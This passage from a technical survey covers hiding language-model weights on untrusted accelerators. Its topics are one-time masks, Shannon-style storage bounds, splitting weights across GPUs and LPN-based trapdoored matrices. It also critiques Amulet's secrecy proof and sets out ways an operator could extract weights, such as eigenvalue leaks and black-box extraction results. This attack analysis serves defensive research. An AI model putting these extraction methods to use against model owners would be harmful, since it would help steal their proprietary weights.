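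Increasing K doesn't solve the problem, even on servers whose secure hardware has many gigabytes of memory. When Saini and colleagues increased K, the attack still always succeeded, and its running time grew only in proportion to K. Recombining K masks takes K × 18,432 multiplications for this layer. At about 3,200 masks, that is as much work as computing rW′ directly for a fresh mask, and the stored masks would still cover less than a quarter of the dimensions. Using a random subset of the stored masks for each token saves work, but the resulting masks still lie in the same subspace, and the attack only needed more samples.

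To cover all 14,336 dimensions, the table of corrections would have to be as large as W′. W′ is itself such a table, since its rows are the corrections for the masks (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. Secure hardware could combine only a few entries of a large table for each mask, as the client in *Maverick* does, but the secrecy of the masks would then depend on a computational assumption.

### Larger stocks of single-use masks

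The secure hardware could also encrypt a stock of single-use corrections and store it outside, as Slalom does. For the 32 masked layers of Llama 3 8B, the corrections take up 0.52 MB per token (32 × 4,096 numbers).

At the speed behind the 187-second figure, an enclave that did nothing else could prepare masks for about 59,000 tokens a day. The corrections would take 31 GB. Prompts use masks just as answers do, so pasting in one very long document could use up a day's supply at once. On a phone, preparing masks would also drain the battery and heat the processor.

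TransLinkGuard masks only one linear layer in each block and relies on permutations for the others. Masking the input to every linear layer would require about 6 MB of corrections per token and four times as much multiplication on the secure hardware. Storing corrections for only 1,250 tokens would then take as much space as the model at 8 bits per weight.

The secure hardware also has to read the stock of masks and corrections back in while the user waits. Keeping them inside the enclave takes up a lot of its memory, and keeping them outside means decrypting some after every linear layer (Hashemi et al., 2020). *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) reports that adding or removing masks took about 4 milliseconds for every 6 MB of data in SGX. One image passing through VGG16 produces about 47 MB, so adding or removing masks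 once for all of it takes about 31 milliseconds. In the same tests, Slalom was about ten times slower than an unprotected GPU.

Single-use masks work only if the secure hardware keeps track of which ones it has used. If the operator could reset the hardware to an earlier state, for example by restoring an old copy of its saved data, it would reissue the same masks, and they would no longer be one-time pads.

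Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could send the device batches of single-use corrections, but they add that the device would then depend on its network connection. Each token would need about 4.2 megabits of corrections, so generating ten tokens a second would take a steady 42 megabits a second, whereas a remote chatbot needs to send only a few bytes of text per token. The server would also do as many multiplications for the masked layers as if it ran them for the user, so an owner who shipped the model to save on servers would save less than expected. However, the server could do this work at quiet times, and the device could work offline until it ran out of corrections.

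SLIP has a trusted machine of this kind, such as a cloud server, which prepares the corrections and takes part in every inference. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that the preparation takes a lot of computation and that the trusted machine has to keep the original matrices of the layers it protects. They reduce the work by splitting only the layers they consider critical and giving the untrusted machine the rest in full.

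Saini and colleagues regard fast inference with fresh masks as an open problem. They expect a solution to require new cryptographic methods, or hardware and software designed together, that can produce the corrections without a full matrix multiplication each time.

### What the answers reveal

An operator who learns nothing about the weights or activations still gets the model's answers, since the device would be useless without them. Masks can't hide what he could work out from the answers alone, because the secure hardware removes every mask before the user sees the result. Researchers therefore compare their schemes with black-box access, in which an attacker can submit inputs and read outputs but sees nothing in between. Mao and colleagues say that black-box attacks are hard to defend against because they only require the model to function normally. They aim to ensure that an attacker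 learns nothing beyond what such access gives him.

Jain and colleagues define this formally using a hypothetical forger who knows only the input, the answer and the part of the model that the untrusted machine already holds. A protocol is secure if he could fake a record of everything the untrusted machine sees and no efficient test could distinguish it from a real one. The real record then contains nothing useful that the forger didn't already know. With one-time pads the forgery is easy, because he can write random numbers in place of the masked activations. The definition doesn't limit what the exposed part of the model reveals, so Jain and colleagues must also assume that this part is of no real help to a thief.

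The baseline can also be measured. Zhou and colleagues compare the accuracy of stolen models with the accuracy that a black-box attacker reaches without the weights. A better black-box attack would raise this baseline.

How much black-box access reveals depends on the model. A single linear layer can be recovered completely by solving the equations at the start of this section. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the research back to Tramèr and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that a moderate number of queries was enough to closely copy linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks. It also distinguishes attackers who want a copy that does well on ordinary inputs from those who want one that matches the original even on inputs designed to cause errors.

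For large language models, the clearest result about actual weights concerns the last layer. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) recounts that Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from commercial models in 2024 through their public interfaces. The layer's shape helps explain why this is possible. In Llama-3.2-3B, the layer contains about an eighth of the model's weights and turns 3,072 activations into scores for 128,256 tokens, so every score vector lies in a 3,072-dimensional subspace. Someone who collects enough score vectors can identify that subspace, much as the operator can with a small set of stored masks. This determines the layer up to an unknown change of coordinates.

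More recent results go beyond the last layer, but they are theoretical. *Identified-Set Geometry* cites a 2025 proof by Golowich and colleagues that an attacker can extract a model in polynomial time if the model has low logit rank and the attacker can see the probability of every possible next token. Low logit rank means roughly that a table of the model's scores, with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every continuation, has far fewer independent rows than its size suggests. Liu and Moitra proved a similar result in 2025 for any low-rank language model, according to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026). Their attacker chooses the beginning of a text and queries the model about what comes next.

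In both cases the attacker learns to imitate the model's behaviour but does not recover the weights of each layer. A polynomial-time attack can still require an impractical number of queries. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) examines how an attacker could recover the weights of attention-based models from outputs alone. It covers a somewhat simplified setting and, by its own account, has no immediate implications for real systems.

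Owners can make such attacks harder by revealing less. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* notes that commercial services typically return probabilities for only the 5 or 20 likeliest tokens, which is less than Golowich and colleagues' proof requires. Secure hardware on a device can return even less, as in Amulet, where it gives the user a classifier's label without the confidence scores. A chatbot could similarly return only its chosen words, but a thief can still train a model on those words. According to Refael and colleagues, the only known defences against black-box attacks are ad hoc, such as limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the answers.

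## Can weights be hidden with perfect secrecy?

Weights can be hidden with perfect secrecy. Adding a dense mask U, drawn uniformly at random, to the weights W makes W + U independent of W, so even an operator with unlimited computing power learns nothing about W from the sum. But with a single accelerator, a perfectly secret scheme can't save the secure hardware any memory, and for one input at a time it can save very little computation. An owner can save more with several accelerators that don't share the data they receive, or with a model that is mostly public.

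### The secret is as large as the weights

Let D be everything the accelerator holds, and let Z be the secret state of the secure hardware, such as a mask or a key. The entropy H(W) is the operator's uncertainty, in bits, about the weights W before he sees D, and H(W | D) is his uncertainty afterward. Perfect secrecy means that seeing D doesn't reduce his uncertainty, so H(W | D) = H(W).

The scheme also has to work, so D and Z together must give xW for every input x. Someone who had both could run the protocol on the input (1, 0, 0, …) to get the first row of W, reset everything to its earlier state, run it on (0, 1, 0, …) to get the second row, and so on. D and Z therefore determine W completely, which means that H(W | D, Z) = 0. It follows that

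H(W) = H(W | D) ≤ H(Z | D) + H(W | D, Z) = H(Z | D) ≤ H(Z).

So the secret state needs at least as many bits as the weights. Claude Shannon similarly proved in 1949 that a perfectly secret cipher needs a key as long as the message. Because the argument resets the state between inputs, the bound holds even for a state that can serve only one query, provided it must work for any input.

A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights takes up 8 GB, or a little less if the weights can be compressed, and the secret state must be just as large. An old SGX enclave with 128 MB has room for 1.6% of that. Current server chips protect enough memory to hold the whole secret, but secure hardware with room for the secret U also has room for the weights W, so the owner saves no secure memory by sending the masked weights elsewhere.

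Designers usually avoid the memory limit by storing a short seed, from which the secure hardware regenerates U when needed. This gives only computational secrecy, because a 256-bit seed can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ masks, and an operator with unlimited time could try them all. Subtracting a wrong mask leaves random 24-bit numbers (with Slalom's modulus), and only about one in 65,536 of these falls within the range of an 8-bit weight. The operator could therefore identify the right seed by checking two dozen weights.

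Storing the masks outside the enclave in encrypted form has the same weakness. The encrypted masks become part of D, and the only secret left in the enclave is the encryption key. If that key is short, the operator could in principle try every key, and if it is as long as the masks, storing it takes as much enclave space as storing the masks themselves.

### The correction takes nearly as long as the layer

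On a server with plenty of secure memory, masking the weights could help only by saving time. This would require a mask U for which the secure hardware can compute xU much faster than xW.

An additive mask U that hides every possible W has to be uniform over all matrices modulo p. Take two weight matrices that differ by 1 in a single entry. If the operator can't tell them apart, adding 1 to that entry of U must leave the distribution of U unchanged. Since repeated additions of 1 reach every value modulo p, all values of that entry must be equally likely, whatever the other entries are. The owner therefore can't use only convenient masks. He needs a fast method for nearly every matrix, and there are too many matrices for that to be possible.

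The count is simplest for programs made of elementary row operations. Such a program starts with the n numbers of x and at each step adds a multiple of one number to another. There are fewer than n² ways to choose the two numbers and p ways to choose the multiplier, so programs with T steps can produce at most (n²p)^T different matrices. An n × n mask has p^(n²) possible values.

For a square layer with n = 4,096 and p close to 2²⁴, n² is also 2²⁴. Each step has at most 2⁴⁸ variants, and there are about 2^(24n²) masks. To reach nearly all of them in T steps, 48T must be at least about 24n², so T must be at least about n²/2, or 8.4 million. Each step takes one multiplication and one addition, and computing xW directly takes 16.8 million of each. The secure hardware could therefore at best halve its work.

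Accepting slightly imperfect secrecy doesn't help much. Programs just 1% shorter than the limit can produce only about one in 2^4,000,000 of all matrices. An operator with unlimited time could test any guess at W by subtracting it from W + U and checking whether a program that short can produce the result, a test that a wrong guess would almost never pass.

Row operations are restricted programs because each step overwrites a number. A program that keeps all its intermediate results has more choices at every step, and the same counting argument gives it a minimum of about 5.8 million steps, or 35% of the ordinary number. If the order of the operations is fixed in advance, as in a circuit, only the multipliers can vary, and the minimum is about n² steps, no fewer than the ordinary number.

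The count allows larger savings for very small moduli. *The asymptotic complexity of matrix reduction over finite fields* (Christofides, 2014) proves that almost all invertible n × n matrices over a field with q elements need about n²/log_q n row operations when n is large, and that a known algorithm achieves this. For arithmetic modulo 2 and n = 4,096, the formula gives n²/12. But a neural network can't use a modulus of 2, because the modulus has to be larger than the results the network computes.

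The counting argument for row operations appears in Braverman, Jain and Newman (2026), *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields*. They build matrices from random row operations and study how many operations it takes for the result to look random. They note that the number must grow roughly as n² for the whole matrix to become statistically random, which removes the saving over ordinary multiplication. The best upper bound they prove for large matrices is about 5.5n² operations, more than five times the work of an ordinary multiplication, and it applies only to fields far larger than any a neural network would use. They conjecture that the true figure is close to n². For practical use, they propose much shorter sequences of operations, whose results only have to look random to an observer with limited computing power.

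These counts cover additions and multiplications, but secure hardware could also look up stored results. If the activations have 8 bits each, each pair of inputs has 65,536 possible combinations of values. The secure hardware could store each combination's contribution to xU, then add up 2,048 stored rows instead of multiplying. For the square layer, this would take 8.4 million additions and no multiplications, but the tables for that layer alone would take up about 1.6 TB at 24 bits per number.

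### Large batches

A busy server or a long prompt can supply many vectors to the same layer at once. If these vectors are the rows of X, the secure hardware needs the matrix XU. The counting bound is weak here because it sets one minimum program length for the whole batch. For 4,096 vectors and n = 4,096, the ordinary method takes 68.7 billion multiplications, and the bound rules out only programs about ten thousand times shorter.

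Algorithms such as Strassen's can multiply two matrices faster than one row at a time. Strassen's algorithm splits each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of eight, and it can repeat this within the blocks. But the secure hardware could use the same algorithm to compute XW without the accelerator, so the owner benefits only if XU is easier to compute than XW.

Multiplying the input X by a uniformly random mask U can't be much easier than multiplying it by the weights W. If the secure hardware had a fast method for multiplying X by a random matrix, it could use that method to compute XW. It would write W as the difference between W + U and U, each of which is uniformly random on its own, then apply the method to both and subtract the results. This would take about twice as long as one such multiplication and wouldn't need an accelerator. A perfect additive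 mask could therefore save at most about half of the secure hardware's work, whatever the batch size.

The argument assumes that the secure hardware can find the fast method for any random matrix. It might instead be able to generate U together with a shortcut for multiplying by U, but be unable to find a shortcut for W + U. For single vectors, the counting bound rules this out because most matrices have no good shortcut. For large batches, it is still undecided whether the hardware could generate a perfectly random U with such a shortcut, because Christofides's result and that of Braverman and colleagues both concern the work for one vector.

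### Amulet's claim of perfect secrecy

Mao and colleagues claim that their system, Amulet, already combines perfect secrecy with high speed. They state that the disguised model has zero mutual information with the original weights after any number of queries, which would mean the operator learns nothing about the weights from it.

Amulet multiplies the weights by secret matrices instead of adding a mask. The GPU holds Q⁻¹WS and receives PXQ, where P, Q and S are secret and invertible. It computes

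(PXQ)(Q⁻¹WS) = PXWS,

so Q cancels. The next layer's disguised weights begin with S⁻¹, which cancels S in the same way. For the non-linear steps, the GPU exchanges these masks for permutations, applies the function to each number, and then restores the masks. The secure hardware only disguises the input and recovers the final output, so it has no correction to compute between layers. On a laptop with SGX, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected GPU and was 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole network in the enclave.

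The storage bound shows that the claim can't be right for a whole network. Mao and colleagues tested ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 43 MB of weights, on colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. To answer a query it has prepared for, the enclave uses a mask for one image (3,072 numbers) and a few small matrices, about 13 kB in all. Anyone with these secrets and the data on the GPU could run the network on any image. An operator with only the GPU data therefore has at most 13 kB of uncertainty about what the network computes.

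The proof has more than one error. Mao and colleagues argue that any W could have produced a given disguised matrix Q⁻¹WS, since suitable Q and S always exist. But they exist only if W and the disguised matrix have the same rank, or number of independent rows, because multiplying by invertible matrices doesn't change the rank. For example, if W has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the second is twice the first, one row of the disguised matrix will also be a multiple of the other. If W is all zeros, so is the disguised matrix.

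If the weights were integers modulo a prime and Q and S were uniformly random, a single disguised matrix would reveal only the rank of the original. This would leak little, because trained weight matrices nearly always have full rank. But Amulet uses real numbers and draws the entries of its masks between −1 and 1. No uniform distribution over all invertible real matrices exists, so the disguised weights also reveal something about the size of the originals. If the matrix is a single number, a weight w becomes ws/q, where s and q are the random numbers. The ratio s/q is as likely to be above 1 in size as below it, so the typical disguised value is about 1 in size for a weight of 1 and about 100 for a weight of 100.

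The proof has a larger gap at the first layer, where the operator can choose the input X. He also sees the result, PXWS, because the GPU computes it. Suppose W has two weights, a and b, in a single column, so that P and S are single numbers. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give PaS and PbS, and dividing the first by the second gives a/b. The proof doesn't cover this case because it sets X to zero "without loss of generality", and PXWS reveals nothing about W when X is zero.

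In the theorem, P stays the same for every query. The actual protocol draws a new P each time, which hides the ratio in this tiny example. In a layer with several outputs, though, the operator could use a few more inputs to work out how the different values of P compare, and so recover WS up to a constant factor. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, this gives him the space spanned by the columns of W, since multiplying by S only mixes those columns.

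### What the GPU sees inside Amulet's transformers

In a transformer, attention exposes more. A layer computes scores from two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, which it gets by multiplying the activations X by the matrices W_q and W_k. Amulet's masks cancel in these products, and the GPU sees

π(XW_q)(XW_k)ᵀπᵀ,

where π is a permutation that changes the order of the tokens. The true scores are all there, in shuffled positions. With only one token there is nothing to shuffle, and the GPU sees the exact score xW_qW_kᵀxᵀ. If an attention layer receives a vector x that the operator has chosen, each such score gives him an equation for the weights.

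The activation function GELU, which GPT-2 and BERT use in place of ReLU, causes a similar problem. Before applying it, Amulet multiplies every value by all the entries of a random matrix and shuffles the products. One entry of that matrix must be exactly 1 so that the secure hardware can recover the correct result. Every true value therefore appears among the numbers that the GPU processes. Li and colleagues stole weights from two language models by matching shuffled activations between queries, though Amulet's additional numbers might make such matching harder.

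The operator can also combine disguised matrices without submitting any queries. Each part of an attention layer, called a head, multiplies by two further matrices, W_v and W_o. Amulet stores them as N⁻¹W_vS and S⁻¹W_oN. It has to use the same N on both sides, because a transformer adds the layer's input to its output, and the two need matching masks. When the operator multiplies the two disguised matrices, S cancels and he gets

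N⁻¹(W_vW_o)N.

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as W_vW_o. (The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged.) For example, if W_vW_o has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and N has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then the disguised matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and both it and W_vW_o have eigenvalues 2 and 3. An operator with two candidate models could compare their eigenvalues with those of the disguised copy to tell which one was disguised.

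The disguised product may leak much more if the owner fine-tuned a public model. If A is W_vW_o and Ã is the disguised product, then NÃ = AN, which is a set of linear equations in the entries of N. The operator doesn't know A exactly, but the public model gives him a close approximation for every head, and all the heads in a layer share the same N. He could try to solve for N and then remove it. It isn't clear how well this would work, because the differences between the public and private weights would act as errors in the equations.

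Mao and colleagues did not test attacks of this kind. They compared the overall distribution of the disguised weights with that of the originals and found that the two looked very different, but this comparison can't detect a preserved rank or preserved eigenvalues. Amulet may still be hard to break in practice, but its security would then depend on how difficult the attacks are, which its information-theoretic proof does not cover.

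### Splitting the weights between accelerators

The storage and counting bounds apply to a single accelerator, or to several that combine the data they receive. If two accelerators do not share their data with each other, as Hashemi and colleagues assume for DarKnight, the owner can have perfect secrecy while using very little of the secure hardware's resources.

The owner draws a uniformly random matrix W₁, sets W₂ = W − W₁, and gives one to each accelerator. Each matrix is uniformly random when seen alone. When an input x arrives, the secure hardware sends x + r to both accelerators and adds their answers:

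(x + r)W₁ + (x + r)W₂ = (x + r)W.

It then subtracts rW, which it computed in advance as in Slalom. The term xU, which caused the problem when there was only one accelerator, is now part of what an accelerator computes.

In the earlier modulo 7 example, W has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5), x = (4, 6) and r = (5, 2). Let W₁ have the rows (6, 2) and (4, 3), so W₂ has the rows (4, 6) and (5, 2). Both accelerators receive x + r = (2, 1). One returns (16, 7) ≡ (2, 0) and the other (13, 14) ≡ (6, 0). Their sum is (8, 0) ≡ (1, 0), and subtracting the stored rW = (5, 1) leaves (3, 6), which is xW.

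The secure hardware does no multiplication online, and it doesn't need to store a mask as large as W, because the matrix that hides W from one accelerator is in the other's memory. Each accelerator does as many multiplications as it would for the unmasked layer. With Slalom's 24-bit modulus, the masked copy on each accelerator is three times as large as a model with 8-bit weights.

The secure hardware still has to compute a correction rW for every query, which is slow. With a third accelerator, it can avoid this too. It draws one mask U for the weights and a new r for each input, and the accelerators compute

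(x + r)(W + U), (x + 2r)(W + 2U) and (x + 3r)(W + 3U).

If the accelerators return a₁, a₂ and a₃, then xW = 3a₁ − 3a₂ + a₃, because every term containing r or U cancels when the brackets are multiplied out. Each accelerator again receives only uniformly random numbers, and the secure hardware doesn't need to prepare or store corrections.

Information theorists have studied this problem since about 2018 under the name of secure distributed matrix multiplication. In their usual setting, a user wants the product of two private matrices and has not prepared any corrections in advance. D'Oliveira, Gaggero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Function Tables for Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication* that the minimum number of workers in this setting is three, or four modulo 2, for schemes that encode the matrices linearly and recover the product as a linear combination of the workers' answers. The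 two-accelerator scheme needs fewer because the secure hardware knows W beforehand and can prepare rW.

More accelerators are needed if some of them may collude. The table gives how many are enough when any T of them may share what they see.

| What the scheme hides | With rW prepared in advance | With nothing prepared |
|---|---|---|
| the input only | 1 | T + 1 |
| the input and the weights | T + 1 | 2T + 1 |

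The right-hand column follows from the general formulas in *Entangled Polynomial Codes for Secure, Private, and Batch Distributed Matrix Multiplication* (2020), applied to matrices that the user doesn't cut into blocks. The 1 in the table is for Slalom, which stays secure however many accelerators see its messages. With rW prepared, the owner can also hide the weights by splitting W into T + 1 random matrices that add up to W, any T of which reveal nothing about it. With only T accelerators, all of them could collude and act as one, so the earlier bounds would apply.

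When nothing is prepared in advance, 2T + 1 workers may not always be the minimum. D'Oliveira and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this is the minimum if the masks sent to any T workers are independent of one another. Without that condition, they prove only that at least three workers are needed when two collude, while the known schemes use five.

Hiding both matrices also takes more communication than hiding one. *On the Capacity of Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication* (2018) compares the two cases by their rate, the fraction of the data downloaded by the user that is useful. For a given number of servers, the rate is lower when both matrices are hidden. The rate approaches 1 in both cases as the number of servers grows, but more slowly when both matrices are hidden.

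Using more accelerators can also reduce the total amount of multiplication. If the user cuts a batch of inputs into K blocks and the columns of W into L blocks, each worker multiplies one masked input block by one masked block of W, and protection against any single worker requires at least KL + K + L workers. With K = L = 1, three workers each do the whole multiplication. With K = L = 4, 24 workers each do a sixteenth of it, so the total falls from 3 times the original work to 1.5 times. The guarantee holds only if no two workers combine their data, which is harder to be sure of with 24 machines than with three.

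None of these schemes protects a model on a customer's phone or server, because the customer controls every accelerator in the machine. They suit an owner who rents GPUs from several cloud companies and worries that one of them might be dishonest or hacked. But communication between the companies' data centres slows inference. Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks, and each needs about four exchanges per token, because some linear layers in a block share an input. If one exchange between data centres takes a millisecond, the exchanges alone add about 0.13 seconds to every token.

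### Keeping a small secret part inside

An owner with only one accelerator can still have perfect secrecy if most of the model is public. The secret state has to be as large as the secret, which can be small when the operator already knows most of W.

Many private models are a public model plus a low-rank adapter. The owner leaves the public weights W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices A and B, so that the layer computes

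x(W₀ + AB) = xW₀ + (xA)B.

The accelerator can hold W₀ undisguised, since anyone can download it. The secure hardware keeps the adapter matrices A and B, computes (xA)B itself, and adds the result to the accelerator's output. The weights on the accelerator don't depend on the adapter, so they reveal nothing about it.

Applying a private adapter takes the same arithmetic as removing a low-rank mask, so on the large Llama 3 8B layer a rank-8 adapter takes about 400 times fewer multiplications than the full matrix. But the operator has only the public weights and no trace of the private adapter, whereas a low-rank mask would leave him with a lightly altered copy of the private weights.

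Rank-8 adapters on every linear layer in Llama 3 8B's blocks would have about 21 million parameters, or 42 MB at 16 bits each. They would fit even in an old SGX enclave.

The activations still need fresh one-time pads, because an operator who could see a layer's input and output could subtract xW₀ and solve for AB. The secure hardware therefore sends x + r and subtracts a prepared rW₀ from the result, as Slalom does for a public model. This reduces hiding the weights to the easier problem of hiding inputs. The owner still needs a fresh correction for every token, which remains a burden on a customer's device.

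TEESlice, a system by Zhang and colleagues, applies the same principle but uses small private layers instead of low-rank adapters. It starts from a public model and trains only the inserted layers, which stay inside the TEE, so every weight influenced by the owner's data is protected (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, *Phantom*, 2025). In Mao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, this design lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 74.68% to 71.53% but raised that of AlexNet, an older network, from 55.63% to 60.11%. They also found TEESlice two to three times slower than Amulet, partly because TEESlice's computation returns to the TEE throughout the network.

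Perfect secrecy for the hidden weights doesn't stop someone from training a similar model. Bai and colleagues report that TEESlice failed against an attacker who had 10% of the owner's training data and fine-tuned the parts of the model outside the TEE. Such an attacker can learn nothing about the hidden weights and still succeed if the public model and the attacker's data are good enough. An owner whose advantage lies in the training data has to protect that data too.

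The owner also has to plan before training to keep the secret part small. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights. If recording the change took only 2 bits per weight, the secret part of an 8-billion-weight model would be 2 GB, and the secure hardware would have to multiply by a dense matrix again. If a company trains a model from scratch and publishes none of it, all of W is secret.

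## Can weights be hidden under computational assumptions at a useful price?

An owner who has one untrusted accelerator and no public base model can still hide the weights W by accepting computational secrecy. The secure hardware replaces the uniformly random mask U with a trapdoored matrix, which looks random to everyone else but has a secret shortcut for computing xU. In theory, with the best of these matrices, computing xU takes a few percent of the work of computing xW. A complete system has much more overhead. MOSAIC, a 2026 system that hides a language model's inputs and weights under assumptions of this kind, takes about half a second per token with a 72-billion-parameter model, and its trusted part is a high-end GPU.

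### A mask with a shortcut

Slalom's pseudorandom generator could produce a mask U that looks random, but the secure hardware would still need a full multiplication to compute xU. No efficient algorithm can tell a trapdoored matrix from a uniformly random one, but whoever generated it has a secret, the trapdoor, that makes multiplying by it fast.

In *Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices*, Braverman and Newman (2025) mask the weights with a trapdoored matrix and each input with a fresh vector r. The four quantities in their protocol are the masked product, two correction terms and the result.

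(x + r)(W + U) − xU − r(W + U) = xW

The table shows them for the earlier example modulo 7, with x = (4, 6) and r = (5, 2).

| Quantity | Value modulo 7 | Who computes it | Possible before x arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + r)(W + U), the masked product | (3, 0) | accelerator | no |
| xU, the correction for the weight mask | (6, 5) | secure hardware, using the trapdoor | no |
| r(W + U), the correction for the input mask | (1, 3) | secure hardware | yes |
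| xW, the result | (3, 6) | secure hardware, by subtraction | no |

The correction xU still can't be computed until the input arrives, but computing it is now fast. The accelerator receives only x + r and W + U, which look random as long as the assumption behind the masks holds.

Benhamouda, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Encrypted Matrix-Vector Products from Secret Dual Codes* that a trapdoored matrix U can also extend any protocol that hides only the vector x so that it hides the weights W too. The client runs the protocol on W + U instead of W, gets x(W + U), and subtracts xU.

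### Learning parity with noise

Most trapdoored matrices rely on a problem called learning parity with noise, or LPN. Suppose someone keeps two numbers a and b secret and publishes four equations about them modulo 7:

a + 2b = 6
3a + b = 0
a + b = 1
a + 3b = 2

If all four equations were correct, an attacker could solve any two to get the answer. But one is wrong, and the attacker doesn't know which. The attacker can solve the equations in pairs and test each solution on the others. The solution a = 3, b = 5 satisfies the first three equations, and no other solution satisfies more than two, so the fourth must be wrong.

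This attack becomes hopeless with more unknowns. Suppose there are 400, and a random fifth of the answers have been replaced with random numbers. The attacker needs 400 correct equations to solve for the secret, and the chance that 400 chosen at random are all correct is 0.8⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2¹²⁹. Cryptographers know better attacks, but none that is efficient when the number of unknowns and the noise are large enough. (The name comes from the original version, which works modulo 2, where a sum is called a parity.)

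In learning with errors, every equation is slightly wrong, whereas in LPN most equations are exactly right and the rest are completely wrong.

To make a mask, the secure hardware needs columns of numbers that look random. It takes a public random matrix A with many more rows than columns, then draws a short secret column b and a noise column e that is mostly zeros. The LPN assumption, in the form needed here, is that no efficient algorithm can tell Ab + e from a column of uniformly random numbers, even if it knows A.

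The secure hardware makes one such column for each column of W, with the same A but a new secret and new noise each time. Together they form the mask

U = AB + S,

where B holds the short secrets and S the sparse noise. To compute xU, the secure hardware multiplies x by A, multiplies the short result by B, and adds xS.

For a square layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, 400 unknowns and 20% noise, the two thin products take 3.3 million multiplications and the sparse one takes 3.4 million. The total of 6.6 million is about 40% of the 16.8 million needed to compute xW. A mask of this size protects only against the simple guessing attack, so a safe mask of this form would need more multiplications.

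The heuristic masks that attackers have broken also use a low-rank matrix and a sparse one, but the rank is far too low and the sparse matrix has far too few nonzero entries. With rank 8 and 1% noise, eight equations chosen at random are all correct 92% of the time.

### What Braverman and Newman proved

Most of the remaining computation comes from the thin products and from S, which has to be fairly dense because the secrets are short. Braverman and Newman reduce both by applying LPN repeatedly. They start with long secrets, which need little noise, and make each set of secrets from a shorter set plus new noise. The last set is so short that multiplying by it takes very little computation.

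The public matrices in this chain are still large, but the accelerator can multiply by them. The secure hardware sends x + r to the accelerator, which returns (x + r)A along with the masked product. The secure hardware then does only the sparse multiplications and the last small dense one. This version groups the corrections differently, as rW and (x + r)U, because the accelerator may see x + r but not x.

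For an n × n weight matrix, their theorem gives these costs, leaving out constant factors:

| | Secure hardware | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, once per matrix | n²(n^ε + ν) | δn^ω |
| Each query | n(n^ε + ν) | δn², on top of the ordinary product |

Here δ is the width of the thin matrix as a fraction of its height, and n^ε is roughly the number of noisy entries in each column. ν is the secret length needed for the chosen security level, and ω is the exponent of the fastest matrix multiplication algorithm, between 2 and 3. Computing xW directly takes n² multiplications, so the secure hardware's share of the work becomes negligible as n grows.

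The theorem depends on the standard LPN assumption that, for some ε below 1 and every fixed δ, no algorithm running in time 2^O(n^c) can distinguish the masks from random numbers with more than an exponentially small advantage. Braverman and Newman note that many researchers believe this for every ε above 0, or at least for quite small values. If ε could be 0.5, a column of 4,096 numbers would need only about 64 noisy entries. But the assumption concerns large n and doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't show that such a mask would be safe at the size of a real layer.

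Secure memory is a separate problem because, according to Benhamouda and colleagues, this protocol inherently requires the client to store the matrix it wants to hide. The input mask r contains sparse noise too, so computing rW requires a few rows of W itself. If the secure hardware kept W outside in encrypted form and fetched only those rows, the operator could see which rows it fetched and so where the noise was. The protocol could help a server that has plenty of secure memory and a slow processor, but not a phone whose secure memory is too small for the model.

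### Public weights are still easier

Setup is also easier for hiding inputs than for hiding weights. If W is public, the client in Braverman and Newman's scheme needs to hide only the vector, so it can have the server multiply W by the public thin matrices. The client then uses these products to make as many input masks as it likes. For each query, the server does exactly one ordinary multiplication.

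If W is secret, the client can't simply send it to the server for this setup. Braverman and Newman get round the problem by swapping the roles. They treat the public thin matrices as the matrix and the columns or rows of W as private vectors, then run the easier protocol on them. In effect, they use input hiding to prepare weight hiding. The client must also generate U and add it to W, which takes more work than computing xW once. (An owner who ships a model could do all this in his own data centre, since he has to do it only once per version.)

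Each query also takes more computation. With δ = 0.1 and a square layer, the server does up to 11% more work than without masking, and the main part of the client's work is 1.5 times what it would be for a public matrix.

Dual LPN, a form of LPN that takes less computation, widens the gap between public and secret weights. Merbaum and colleagues use it for their input masks, which combine a few rows of a public matrix, so there is no dense secret to multiply by. Dual LPN adds nothing to the server's work per query when W is public, but Braverman and Newman find that using it throughout would double the server's work when W is secret.

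Recent systems for language models use this advantage. Because W is public, anyone can do and check the setup for Maverick, which Merbaum and colleagues built. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) also uses open weights. Its client can use the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 179 MB of local storage instead of the 140 GB needed to run it locally.

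### Faster trapdoored matrices

Vaikuntanathan and Zamir independently developed trapdoored matrices in 2025. According to *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025), they wanted to speed up algorithms that multiply by random matrices, including one for classification, rather than hide data. If an algorithm can't distinguish a trapdoored matrix from a random one, it should work just as well with the trapdoored matrix and run faster. Braverman and Newman say that this construction is very similar to their own and could slightly reduce the server's work, but would about double the client's.

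Benhamouda and colleagues found a simpler construction that leaves the server's work unchanged. Their mask is the product of a public matrix H and a secret sparse matrix E. They choose H so that the client can multiply by it quickly alone. For example, half of H can be a circulant matrix, in which every row is the previous row shifted by one place. Fast algorithms exist for multiplying by such a matrix because it is the same as multiplying two polynomials.

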